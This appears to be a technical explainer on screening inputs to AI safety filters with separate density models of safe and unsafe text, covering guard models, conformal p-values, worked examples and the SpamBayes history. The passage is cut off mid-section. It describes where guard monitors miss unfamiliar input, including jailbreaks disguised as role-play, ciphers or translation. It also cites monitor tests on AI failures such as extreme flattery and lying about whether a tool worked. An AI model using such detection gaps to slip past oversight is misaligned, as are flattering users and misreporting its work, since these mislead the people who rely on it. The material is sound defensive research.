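# Dual-detector out-of-distribution screening: using separate density models of safe and unsafe text to flag inputs that fit neither

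## Text safety filters and the densities of safe and unsafe text

Text safety filters check what people type into an AI system and what the system writes back. Developers build these filters from examples of safe and unsafe text. Dual-detector out-of-distribution screening flags inputs that resemble neither set, on the theory that the filter has little evidence for judging them. "Out-of-distribution" (OOD) means unlike the data used to fit a model.

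### Guard models and their training

Most text safety filters are guard models, which are classifiers, separate from the model that answers, that label a prompt or response safe or unsafe. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, describes two places to use them. An input guard reads the user's prompt before it reaches the main model. An output guard reads the response before it reaches the user, which helps when an innocent-looking request produces a harmful answer. Products may use one or both.

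Guards learn from labelled examples. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set of 1.19 million prompts and responses, some labelled by people and many generated by other models. A written policy defined unsafe text using nine categories of harm, including violence, self-harm and leaks of personal data. To cover each category, the team prompted language models with keywords, such as "TNT" and "black powder" for explosives. They also wrote matched pairs, such as "How to make a bomb" (unsafe) and "How to make a cake" (safe), so that the classifier would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of unsafe text.

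Other developers use far less data, or somewhat more. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists training sets ranging from 10,500 examples for Google's ShieldGemma to 2.80 million for a guard called YuFeng-XGuard. Even the largest is a finite sample, so users will eventually type something it doesn't include.

A guard returns a verdict on that too. A typical classifier computes one raw score for each label, $z_{\text{safe}}$ and $z_{\text{unsafe}}$, and turns the pair into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

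$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}}+e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

The two probabilities always add up to one, so the filter cannot output "neither". They depend only on the difference between the scores, so an unsafe score of 4 and a safe score of 1 give a 95% probability of "unsafe", as do scores of −6 and −9. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues treat always returning a prediction as a general drawback of machine-learned models, since the input may be nothing like the training data.

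A filter can also be highly confident in its verdict on unfamiliar text. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, which may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs. Its training did not reward it for detecting that an airplane looks like neither. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", but that label is for content on which reasonable policies differ, and it doesn't help with kinds of text absent from the guard's training data.

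### Turning resemblance into a number

To measure how closely a text resembles the training examples, a filter usually starts from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Similar texts have embeddings that lie close together. According to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026), a model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a list of numbers for each token that takes its neighbours into account, and then combines these lists into one, often by averaging. The resulting embedding typically has between 384 and 3,072 numbers, according to *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026). In that paper's example, a sentence about a cat sleeping on a sofa lies near one about a dog resting on a couch and far from one about a falling stock market.

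How similar two texts appear depends on how developers trained the embedding model. Baidya points out that a model trained to put paraphrases close together will not necessarily put a question close to its correct answer. This matters for safety because a locked-out tenant and a burglar can ask about the same lock in almost the same words, and an embedding that mostly captures topic will put their requests close together.

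A density model is fitted to examples and scores how probable a new input is among inputs of that kind. A model fitted to the safe training examples gives the safe density, and one fitted to the unsafe examples gives the unsafe density. Three types of density model are common.

**A Gaussian** treats the embeddings of the examples as a single cloud, roughly the shape of a stretched ball. Fitting it means computing the centre of the cloud, $\mu$, and a table called the covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which records how widely the cloud spreads in each direction. The score of a new text $x$ with embedding $z$ is its Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the centre measured in units of the cloud's spread in each direction:

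$$d(x)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

Suppose a cloud of points has a spread of 10 from east to west and 1 from north to south. A point 5 units east of the centre has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5 and is well inside the cloud, while a point 5 units north has a distance of 5 and is far outside it. Under a Gaussian, the logarithm of the density is a constant minus $d^2/2$, where $d$ is the Mahalanobis distance, so ranking texts by increasing distance is the same as ranking them by decreasing density.

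**Nearest-neighbour distance** does not assume that embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) used it on images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, but it can also be applied to text. The method stores the embeddings of all the training examples and measures the distance from a new input to the $k$-th closest one ($k=50$ in one experiment). A large distance means the input is in a sparse region. They dropped the Gaussian assumption because the embeddings failed a standard statistical test for it when they checked each class.

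**Perplexity** needs no embedding of the whole text. A language model reads the text from left to right and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of $N$ tokens $u_1,\dots,u_N$,

$$\text{perplexity}(x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(u_i\mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right)$$

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is under a language model. If the model gives every token a probability of one in a hundred, the perplexity is 100. A language model trained further on safe conversations alone therefore serves as a density model of safe text. There is some evidence that perplexity tracks familiarity. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) used perplexity as a stand-in for unfamiliarity and checked it on OLMo, a model with a public training corpus, where it correlated strongly with how often the word sequences in a statement occurred in that corpus.

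### Thresholds and error rates

Guards and density models both produce scores. A filter turns these scores into decisions by flagging any text that scores above a threshold. The following example uses fifteen texts with made-up suspicion scores.

| Texts | Scores |
|---|---|
| Ten safe | 5, 8, 12, 15, 20, 24, 31, 38, 47, 66 |
| Five harmful | 35, 52, 61, 74, 90 |

With the threshold at 50, the filter flags four of the five unsafe texts, so its recall, the share of unsafe texts it flags, is 80%. It also flags one in ten safe texts, so its false positive rate (FPR), the share of safe texts it flags, is 10%. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the FPR.

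Comparing two filters fairly requires holding one of these rates fixed. FPR at 95% recall is the false positive rate at the highest threshold that still catches at least 95% of the harmful texts. With only five harmful texts, the filter must catch all of them, so the threshold has to drop just below 35. Three safe texts (38, 47 and 66) then score above it, so the FPR at 95% recall is 30%.

AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen safe one. Random scoring gives 0.5. In the table, the harmful text scores higher in 45 of the 50 pairs of one harmful and one safe text, so the AUROC is 0.90.

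Research on OOD detection uses the same metric names for a different comparison, between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, whether or not any are harmful, so its results tables are easy to misread. In Sun and colleagues, FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. Averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images, the rate was 29% with nearest-neighbour distance and 38% with Mahalanobis distance.

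On text, the order can differ. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested all three kinds of score on a small language model, using the model's own training corpus as the familiar text and five outside collections as the unfamiliar text. Perplexity reached a mean AUROC of 0.78, Mahalanobis distance 0.68 and nearest-neighbour distance 0.65. On posts from the forum 4chan, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.35, below the 0.5 expected by chance, because it mostly rated the posts as more typical than the training text. A claim about "the density of safe text" should therefore refer to a particular density model, and the reliability of that model's scores has to be assessed separately.

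Off-the-shelf guards are hard to test on unfamiliar harms because their developers have already trained them on most catalogued harms. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own guard on about 85,000 conversations that left out seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat a model's safety training), extreme flattery of the user and lies about whether a software tool had worked. They set the threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. Its recall was 90.8% on the kinds of harm it had trained on and averaged 38.8% on the seven others, ranging from 82.7% on attempts to control the user to 0.0% on insecure computer code.

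### Harmful, unfamiliar, uncertain

Harmfulness, unfamiliarity and classifier uncertainty can each occur without the other two. Whether a text is harmful depends on what it says or helps someone do, judged by some policy. Whether it is unfamiliar depends on how it compares with one particular training set. A classifier is uncertain about a text when it assigns nearly equal probabilities to "safe" and "unsafe".

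The prompt "How to make a bomb" is unambiguously harmful. It appears almost word for word in Qwen3Guard's training data, and any competent guard model classifies it as unsafe with high confidence.

A harmless text can still be unfamiliar to a safety filter, such as a polite question about dinner written in Swahili and given to a guard trained on English. Feng and colleagues ran a similar test with 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili. Their guard flagged none of them on its own, but flagged 98.4% when combined with a Mahalanobis detector. The dinner question might be familiar to Qwen3Guard, which covers 119 languages.

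"How do I kill the mould in my bathroom?" is a harmless and familiar kind of question, but a guard model that has learned to associate "kill" with violence may score it near the middle, between safe and unsafe. XSTest, one of the test sets that Artificial Analysis used, contains 250 safe prompts built around similarly alarming words. The Qwen Team found disputed cases by training one classifier on extra safe examples and another on extra unsafe ones, then labelling texts "controversial" where the two disagreed. These texts came from the training collection itself, so unfamiliarity explains little of the disagreement.

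Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model might decline to answer. Ambiguity rejection is for inputs in a region where the labels overlap or the model has the boundary wrong, and novelty rejection is for inputs too unlike the training examples. More training data may not reduce ambiguity, since some texts could go either way. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, make the same distinction by testing each label separately and keeping the ones that fit. With two labels, their method keeps both for an ambiguous input and neither for a novel one, a difference that a guard's single probability cannot record.

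A guard model's uncertainty may be a poor way to find unfamiliar text. Li and colleagues tested the equivalent with a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task on which it was 96% accurate. They set an uncertainty limit that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs, but it also accepted more than 92% of the pairs from two other datasets. The classifier was about as certain on unfamiliar pairs as on familiar ones, so its uncertainty was close to useless for telling them apart.

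The literature describes four ways for a filter to handle an input that resembles neither its safe nor its unsafe examples. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses both densities and flags any input that is improbable under each of them. A filter can also compare the two scores through the density ratio, which is the probability of the input under one density divided by its probability under the other. *Trust The Typical* (2026) ignores the unsafe examples and flags whatever is improbable as safe text. Feng and colleagues propose keeping an ordinary guard and adding a single novelty detector beside it.

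## How two density models identify text that fits neither class

The two-density rule flags a text only if it is improbable under both the safe and the unsafe density. Each density has its own threshold, and the filter never compares the two scores with each other.

### The procedure

A developer starts with two piles of labelled text and takes these steps:

1. Set aside part of each pile for calibration, which here means setting the thresholds. Use these texts for nothing else, including training the embedding model.
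2. Turn every text into an embedding.
3. Fit the safe density to the remaining safe texts and the unsafe density to the remaining unsafe texts.
4. Score the safe calibration texts under the safe density and the unsafe calibration texts under the unsafe density. Keep both lists of scores.
5. When a new text arrives, score it under both densities and convert each score into a p-value by comparing it with the matching list.
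6. Flag the text if its safe p-value is at or below the safe limit and its unsafe p-value is at or below the unsafe limit.

The p-value is a rank. Write $s_c(x)$ for the score of text $x$ under the density of class $c$ (safe or unsafe), with higher scores meaning more probable, and $x_1,\dots,x_{n_c}$ for the calibration texts of that class. Then

$$p_c(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i : s_c(x_i)\le s_c(x)\}}{n_c+1}$$

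Suppose there are 199 safe calibration texts and only one scores as low as the new text. The safe p-value is then (1 + 1)/(199 + 1), or 1%, so the new text is near the bottom of the safe range.

Raw densities are awkward to use because the density of an ordinary text depends on the embedding and on how widely its class spreads. Ranks put both classes on the same scale, and they only require the density model to put texts in roughly the right order. Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, call this "ordering consistency" and note that it is a much weaker requirement than estimating the density accurately. The score can therefore be a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance with the sign reversed.

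Each class needs its own calibration list because an overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in one class. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the example of a predictor with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women. Separate lists also allow a different error limit for each class, which Vovk wanted for spam filtering because losing a real email usually does more harm than letting a spam message through.

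Two p-values and two limits give four possible outcomes:

| Safe p-value | Unsafe p-value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | At or below the limit | Safe only |
| At or below the limit | Above the limit | Unsafe only |
| Above the limit | Above the limit | Both |
| At or below the limit | At or below the limit | Neither |

The rule flags only texts that fit neither class. If a text fits just one class, the filter labels it safe or unsafe accordingly. Some texts fit both, like the question about a lock that either a locked-out tenant or a burglar might ask, and the filter needs another way to decide those, such as its usual classifier.

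If a developer raises the unsafe limit to 100%, every text meets the unsafe condition, and the rule becomes a detector that models only safe text. With the same safe density and safe limit, the two-density rule therefore never flags a text that a safe-only detector would pass. The unsafe density removes recognisable harms from the flagged texts, leaving the unfamiliar ones. This is useful if the filter will treat the two groups differently, for instance by refusing known harms and sending unfamiliar texts to a person. A developer who simply wants to block everything that doesn't look safe gains little from the second density.

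### Why the safe limit caps false alarms

The share of safe inputs that the rule flags cannot, on average, exceed the safe limit. The proof is short. Take the $n$ safe calibration texts and one new safe text, and rank all $n+1$ of them by their scores under the safe density, lowest first. If the new text comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to land in any of the $n+1$ positions. With no ties, its p-value is its position divided by $n+1$. For a safe limit $\alpha$, the p-value is at or below $\alpha$ only in the lowest $\lfloor \alpha(n+1)\rfloor$ positions, where the brackets mean rounding down. So

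$$P(p_{\text{safe}}\le\alpha)=\frac{\lfloor \alpha(n+1)\rfloor}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

Ties can only raise the p-value, which makes a flag less likely. And the rule also requires a low unsafe p-value before it flags anything, which can only remove flags:

$$P(\text{flag}\mid\text{safe})\le P(p_{\text{safe}}\le\alpha\mid\text{safe})\le\alpha$$

By the same reasoning, the share of familiar unsafe texts classified as "neither" cannot exceed the unsafe limit.

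The proof holds however good or bad the density models are. Two models that assigned scores at random would also satisfy the guarantee, and with 1% limits they would flag about one text in 10,000, familiar or not. The guarantee therefore covers only false alarms, and the number of unfamiliar texts the rule catches depends entirely on the densities.

The theorem's only assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration texts and the new text is equally probable. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable, but the assumption fails when the users change. If a developer calibrates on English conversations and then launches in Kenya, harmless messages in Swahili do not come from the calibration source, and the filter may flag nearly all of them without contradicting the theorem.

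The bound holds on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected, but any real developer has just one, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) stress in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. With a 1% limit, the smallest set that works has 99 texts, and the filter treats a text as unlike safe text whenever it scores at or below the lowest of the 99. On average, the filter makes this mistake on 1% of safe texts, but about one developer in seven draws an unlucky set that pushes the rate above 2%.

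Larger calibration sets reduce the problem. Vovk proves a bound that holds for a single calibration set at a chosen confidence level. At 95% confidence and a 1% limit, the true rate is at most about 2.4% with 1,000 calibration texts and 1.3% with 10,000. Safe text is plentiful, so a developer can usually collect the larger number.

### A worked example

Suppose an embedding is a single number, $x$, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for safe texts and 4 for unsafe texts. Suppose also that both limits are 1%. In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.576 standard deviations from the mean in either direction, so a text fits the safe class if $x$ is between −2.576 and 2.576, and the unsafe class if $x$ is between 1.424 and 6.576.

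| Value of $x$ | Outcome | Share of safe texts | Share of unsafe texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −2.576 | Neither | 0.5% | Almost none |
| −2.576 to 1.424 | Safe only | 91.8% | 0.5% |
| 1.424 to 2.576 | Both | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 2.576 to 6.576 | Unsafe only | 0.5% | 91.8% |
| Above 6.576 | Neither | Almost none | 0.5% |

The rule flags 0.5% of safe texts, half of what the guarantee allows. The other half of the improbable safe texts lie on the right-hand side, where the filter misclassifies them as unsafe.

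Now take a text at $x=-16$. It is 16 standard deviations from the safe centre and 20 from the unsafe one, so it resembles nothing in the training data, and the two-density rule flags it. A classifier based on the density ratio gives a very different answer. The logarithm of the ratio is

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{safe}}(x)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x)}=\frac{(x-4)^2-x^2}{2}=8-4x$$

At $x=-16$ this comes to 72 nats (units of natural logarithm), or odds of about $2\times10^{31}$ to 1 in favour of "safe" if the two classes are equally common. The figure keeps growing the further left a text lies, reaching 408 nats at $x=-100$.

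Hechtlinger and colleagues trace this to Bayes' rule, which calculates the probability of a label by dividing by the overall probability of the input. The division cancels out the fact that the input was improbable. The input lies in the tail of both classes, and the classifier picks the less improbable one with great confidence.

Letting the classifier abstain when it is unsure doesn't solve the problem. Under the standard rule, which the engineer C. K. Chow introduced in 1957, a system declines to answer when the probability of its best label is below a threshold. If the probabilities are right, no other rule makes fewer errors for the same number of refusals. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out how the error rate falls as a system declines more inputs. With the threshold at 99%, a filter in this example would decline every text between about 0.85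 and 3.15, where the two classes overlap, but it would accept the text at −16 as safe.

A detector that models only safe text, as in *Trust The Typical*, flags the text at −16. But it also flags everything above 2.576, including 92% of the known unsafe texts, and its output doesn't distinguish those from text that fits neither class.

### Using one density for both classes

A single density fitted to all the training text can miss text that fits neither class, depending on the density's shape. Suppose safe texts follow $N(0,1)$ and unsafe texts follow $N(10,1)$, in equal numbers. A Gaussian fitted to both classes together has mean 5 and variance 26 (1 from the spread within each class and 25 from the gap between them), which gives a standard deviation of 5.1. This density is highest at $x=5$, so a rule that flags improbable text would miss a text there. But that text lies 5 within-class standard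 deviations from each class mean. Fewer than one in a million training examples would be that far from their own class mean, so the two-density rule flags the text.

A pooled density with two humps avoids this mistake. Dubuisson and Masson proposed a rule based on such a density in 1993, according to Le Capitaine and Frélicot's *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules* (2012). The rule adds up the class densities, weighted by how common each class is, and rejects an input if the total is too low. They called this distance rejection, to distinguish it from Chow's ambiguity rejection. It is the same idea as the novelty rejection that Hendrickx and colleagues describe. In the example, the total is very low at $x=5$, so the rule correctly rejects the text.

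A single threshold on total density can fail when one class is much rarer than the other. Suppose 99% of the examples are safe and 1% are unsafe. Rejecting 1% of safe texts requires a total density threshold of 0.0143. The total density at the centre of the unsafe class is only 0.0040, because the class's 1% weight scales it down, so the filter would flag every known unsafe text as unfamiliar. Giving each class its own threshold solves this problem, and Le Capitaine and Frélicot credit that step to 1998 work by Muzzolini, Yang and Pierson.

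Nearest-neighbour distance is another pooled score that works in the gap between classes, since a text at $x=5$ has no close neighbours of either kind. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that uses this score in production at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company. The system computes the average distance from a conversation to its ten nearest training examples, safe or unsafe. It keeps the conversation for further study if that distance is above the 99th percentile of the same score among the training examples. It then groups the conversations it has kept and passes a group to human staff once it has at least 30 members, so that staff don't spend time on isolated odd messages.

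Separate thresholds can still catch text that a pooled threshold misses if one class is more tightly packed than the other. Suppose safe examples typically lie 0.3 from their neighbours and unsafe ones 0.05, because many of the unsafe examples are variations on a few requests. The pooled threshold might be 0.4. A new text that lies 0.2 from the closest unsafe examples and 0.6 from the closest safe ones would then pass as familiar. But 0.2 is four times the usual distance between neighbouring unsafe examples, so the two-density rule would flag the text. How often this happens in real traffic would have to be measured, and Ming and colleagues' design has the advantage of needing only one threshold and no assumption about which class a new text is closest to.

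### Per-class tests on images and digits

Most of the evidence on separate class densities comes from image recognition. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) fits a Gaussian to each class's activations in the next-to-last layer of an image classifier, then scores a new image by its Mahalanobis distance to the closest class. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the distances to all the other classes do too. With two classes, flagging such images is therefore the two-density rule with one threshold instead of two.

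Lee and colleagues give all the classes the same covariance matrix, so the clouds have different centres but the same shape. They show that Gaussians of this form give label probabilities of the same form as a softmax classifier. The softmax depends only on the difference between the squared distances to the classes, such as $8-4x$ in the worked example, while the smallest distance retains information about how far the input is from all the classes.

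Lee and colleagues reported strong results, but the plain distance accounts for only part of them. They trained a network on small photographs of ten kinds of object, used images of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs, and set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. The classifier's confidence detected 32% of the house numbers, the smallest Mahalanobis distance detected 55%, and an earlier method called ODIN detected 87%. The distance reached 96% only after Lee and colleagues added small perturbations to each image and combined the distances from several layers of the network, using weights tuned on validation data.

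Hechtlinger and colleagues fit each class separately, with its own density and threshold, in a procedure nearly identical to the one above. Their method belongs to conformal prediction, a family of methods that use p-values to return a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. If the input fits no class, the set is empty, which Hechtlinger and colleagues read as "I don't know". Earlier conformal methods tried to avoid empty sets, but theirs treats them as a useful output.

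They tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. All 100 images of random noise got the empty set, even with a limit of 1%. So did all 11 Jackson Pollock paintings, seven of which a standard classifier had assigned to categories such as "spider web" and "poncho" with a probability above 50%. But the limit for the paintings was 50%, high enough to exclude half of ordinary photographs from their own category, and a quarter of ordinary photographs also got the empty set. Detecting unfamiliar images with realistic structure therefore meant rejecting many more ordinary photographs than detecting noise did.

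Their other experiment had two classes, like a safety filter. A network trained to tell men from women in one collection of celebrity photographs was 96% accurate on that collection and 58% accurate on another, where the faces were less neatly aligned. Per-class densities revealed the failure, but how it appeared depended on the limit. With a low limit, many of the new photographs fitted both classes, and with a high limit, many fitted neither. The same could happen with a text filter, and the two-density rule does not flag a text that fits both classes, however unfamiliar it is.

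*Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (Guan and Tibshirani, 2019) describes the same four outcomes for two classes and shows that plain class densities can assign them poorly. In its simulation, each point has ten numbers. The two known classes differ mainly in the first number, a group of outliers differs from both in the second, and the other eight are noise. With a 5% limit, per-class densities gave the empty set to only 46% of the outliers and the correct single label to 57% of the familiar points, compared with 94% of the familiar points for a method based on the ratio of each class density to the overall density of the training data.

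A detector that used only the second number would have caught about 85% of the outliers, but a density uses all ten, and eight of them only add noise. Text embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so the effect can be far worse. In an idealised Gaussian cloud with 768 dimensions, the squared distance of a familiar text from the centre averages 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. Moving a text three standard deviations in one direction adds only 9 to its squared distance. At a 1% limit, the filter would flag about 2% of such texts. This kind of density can detect unfamiliar text only if the text differs in many directions at once, or by a great deal in a few.

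Guan and Tibshirani's method, BCOPS, caught 84% of the outliers. It trains a classifier to tell each known class apart from a batch of unlabelled new data, so it learns which features matter. A text filter could use a log of recent traffic as that batch, but only once the log contained enough of the new kind of text. Guan and Tibshirani also compared five versions on images of handwritten digits, with 0 to 5 in the training data and 6 to 9 only in the test data. Per-class densities did worst on both the known and the unknown digits. Even the ratio methods, which don't look for sparse regions, detected more of the unknown digits. Ratio methods caught only 20% of the outliers in the simulation, however, so their success with digits depended on the new shapes happening to differ from the old ones in ways that also separated the old ones from each other.

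### Fitting the densities to text

Unsafe examples are usually scarcer than safe ones, which can make calibration difficult. With $n$ calibration texts, the lowest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$. If a developer holds out 50 unsafe texts, no input can have an unsafe p-value below about 2%, so a rule with a 1% limit will never flag anything. A 1% limit requires at least 99 unsafe calibration texts. Raising the unsafe limit to 5% reduces the minimum to 19, but the rule may then assign up to 5% of familiar unsafe texts to "neither". That may be acceptable, since those texts would still be flagged.

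The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate from few examples. For an embedding of 768 numbers, it contains 295,296 distinct entries. With 768 or fewer examples, the fitted Gaussian has zero spread in at least one direction, so the Mahalanobis distance, which divides by the spread, is undefined. Somewhat larger samples give a misleading distance. If a developer fits a Gaussian in 768 dimensions to 1,000 examples, and the texts do follow a Gaussian, the squared distances of those examples will average about 767, while those of new texts from the same distribution will average about 3,340. Calibrating on held-out texts corrects for this by raising the threshold. This keeps the false alarm rate at its target, but the filter loses much of its ability to detect unusual text.

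The usual remedy is covariance shrinkage, which blends the estimated matrix $\hat\Sigma$ with a perfectly round cloud of the same average spread:

$$\Sigma_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\hat\Sigma+\lambda\,\bar v\,I$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average variance over all directions, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the true variance in some direction is 1, but the few unsafe examples lie close together and give an estimate of 0.01. A new unsafe text one unit from the centre in this direction then has a distance of 10, so it looks very untypical of unsafe text. If $\bar v=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the blended variance is 0.505 and the distance falls to 1.4.

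*TrajGuard* (2026), a method for detecting jailbreaks while a model is still generating its response, uses shrinkage for this reason. It reduces the model's activations to the directions in which the data vary most, then fits separate Gaussians to the benign and malicious examples. Dropping the other directions makes the covariance matrix smaller and easier to estimate. It is also a risk for the two-density rule, because unfamiliar text may differ from the training data in the dropped directions.

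Another way to cope with a small class is to share one covariance matrix between the classes, as Lee and colleagues do. The safe examples then help to estimate the shape of the unsafe distribution, but this works only if the two distributions have similar shapes. Safe text includes recipes, homework, legal questions and small talk, so there is no particular reason to expect it to vary in the same way as text about weapons or self-harm.

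"Unsafe" is a policy category, and its members may have nothing else in common. Fitting a single Gaussian to both bomb recipes and leaked home addresses repeats the mistake of the pooled density within one class. If the two topics are equally common and follow $N(0,1)$ and $N(10,1)$, the fitted unsafe density is again centred at 5. Only 1% of held-out unsafe texts lie more than about 7.3 from that centre, so a 1% limit accepts everything between about −2.3 and 12.3 as familiar unsafe text. That range includes the gap between the two topics, where the screen should label texts "neither".

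The natural fix is to fit a separate density to each harm category and flag a text only if it fits neither the safe class nor any of the harm categories. Hechtlinger and colleagues did this for 1,000 image categories. Because each density is fitted separately, a developer can add a new harm without refitting the old ones. The proof of the safe limit still holds, since extra conditions can only remove flags. But each category needs at least 99 calibration texts of its own for a 1% limit, and rare harms are least likely to have that many. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids the shape problem without any categories, so it is probably the safer default for the unsafe class.

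A developer can also estimate both densities with a language model instead of embeddings. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 40,000 examples to fill in hidden words in a text, given a label of safe or unsafe. How well the model fills them in under each label gives an estimate of that label's density. Their guard uses only the difference between the two densities to reach a verdict. Training for a correct difference allows both densities to be low, so they added a second training goal that rewards a high density under the true label. A two-density rule would depend on that second goal, and it could use the two scores the guard already computes.

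### The closest test on text

The full procedure fits a separate density to each class and sets a limit for each using held-out text, but no published study appears to have tested it on safe and unsafe text. Yang and colleagues come closest with AdaptiveGuard. They trained a small language model as a guard on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts, all under 100 characters long. Like Lee and colleagues, they then computed a centre for each class and one shared covariance matrix, and flagged any prompt whose Mahalanobis distance to the nearer centre exceeded a single threshold.

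Yang and colleagues tested the filter on 1,050 harmful prompts disguised with ten jailbreak techniques, including role-play scripts, simple ciphers and translation into Zulu. The filter flagged 95.5% of them. The test also included 954 ordinary prompts, some safe and some openly harmful, which the filter was not supposed to flag. Of all the prompts it flagged, 96.8% were disguised, which implies about 33 false flags, or 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. The threshold was set at the 99th percentile of the training distances, so this rate should have been near 1%. It was probably higher because they calculated the percentile from the same prompts they had used to train the guard and fit the Gaussians, which tends to make the distances too small. Step 1 of the procedure sets aside calibration texts to prevent this.

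The detection rate is impressive but probably overstates the guard's ability. Yang and colleagues had trained the guard to separate 17,176 other jailbreak prompts, given as examples of unusual input, from ordinary prompts, so its training already included disguised requests. Some of the disguises are also easy to spot, since a long role-play script looks nothing like a question of under 100 characters. Every unusual prompt in the test was harmful, so a filter that flagged all unusual text, including a harmless question about dinner in Swahili, would have got the same score.

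## Comparing the two scores with each other instead of testing each one

A filter with two density models can also divide one density by the other to judge which class fits a text better. Most guards already do this in effect, because a classifier trained to separate safe from unsafe text estimates the ratio without computing either density. The ratio has strong mathematical support, but in 2002 the developers of a spam filter documented unusually clearly where it fails.

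### The case for the density ratio

If every text comes from one of the two classes, and the densities are accurate, no rule catches more unsafe text at the same false positive rate than a threshold on the density ratio. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved this in 1933, and the argument is short. Suppose a filter flags a text when $p_{\text{unsafe}}(x)/p_{\text{safe}}(x)$ is above some threshold $t$. Let $A$ be the set of texts it flags, and let $B$ be the set that some rival rule flags, with an FPR no higher than the filter's. The quantity $p_{\text{unsafe}}(x)-t\,p_{\text{safe}}(x)$ is positive for every text in $A$ and zero or negative for every other text. Adding it up over $A$ therefore gives at least as large a total as adding it up over $B$:

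$$P_{\text{unsafe}}(A)-t\,P_{\text{safe}}(A)\;\ge\;P_{\text{unsafe}}(B)-t\,P_{\text{safe}}(B)$$

Here $P_{\text{unsafe}}(A)$ is the filter's recall and $P_{\text{safe}}(A)$ is its FPR. Since the rival's FPR is no higher, its recall can't be higher either.

The ratio's advantage can be very large, because dividing one density by the other cancels whatever the two classes have in common. Suppose an embedding has 768 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classes differ only in the first number, which averages 0 for safe texts and 4 for unsafe ones. At an FPR of 1%, the ratio catches 95% of unsafe texts, since it depends only on that first number. A detector that flags texts with a low safe density catches about 3%, because random variation in the other 767 numbers obscures the difference. The two-density rule hardly separates the classes, because with limits of 1%,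 more than 96% of texts fit both densities.

If the theorem's assumption holds, every text belongs to one of the classes, so the two-density rule is wrong whenever it labels a text "neither".

The assumption is the weak point because both error rates in the proof are measured only on texts from the two classes. A text from a third source affects neither rate, so the filter can give it any verdict and still be optimal. The ratio's confident verdict on the remote text in the earlier Gaussian example therefore doesn't contradict the theorem.

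### How SpamBayes came to have two scores

SpamBayes was an open-source email filter that volunteers developed in 2002. Its users sorted some of their email into spam and "ham" (wanted email), and the filter scored new messages by the words in them.

According to SpamBayes' *Background Reading*, the project started from a scheme by the programmer Paul Graham, a kind of naive Bayes classifier. Such a classifier roughly estimates the density ratio by multiplying the evidence from individual words as though they occurred independently. Nearly all of the scores from Graham's scheme were close to 0 or 1, including many of the wrong ones. Correlated words are one likely reason. Emails written in HTML, the formatting language of web pages, tend to contain "font", "table" and colour codes together. If ten such words are each nine times as common in spam as in ham, naive Bayes multiplies them into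 odds of 3.5 billion to 1 in favour of spam, although together they show little more than that the email is in HTML.

Gary Robinson then suggested several alternatives. One family of methods measured how many standard deviations a message's score was from the typical ham score and from the typical spam score. The project's history gives the example of a message 50 standard deviations from ham and 40 from spam. Comparing the two distances would make it definitely spam, but the message is far from typical of either, so the developers decided that "unsure" was the only sensible answer, which is the two-density rule in one dimension. The developers later replaced these methods with another of Robinson's proposals because they were awkward to train.

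Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, starts with the share of spam emails that contain a word $w$, called $b(w)$, and the share of ham emails that contain it, $g(w)$. Their relative size is

$$p(w)=\frac{b(w)}{b(w)+g(w)}$$

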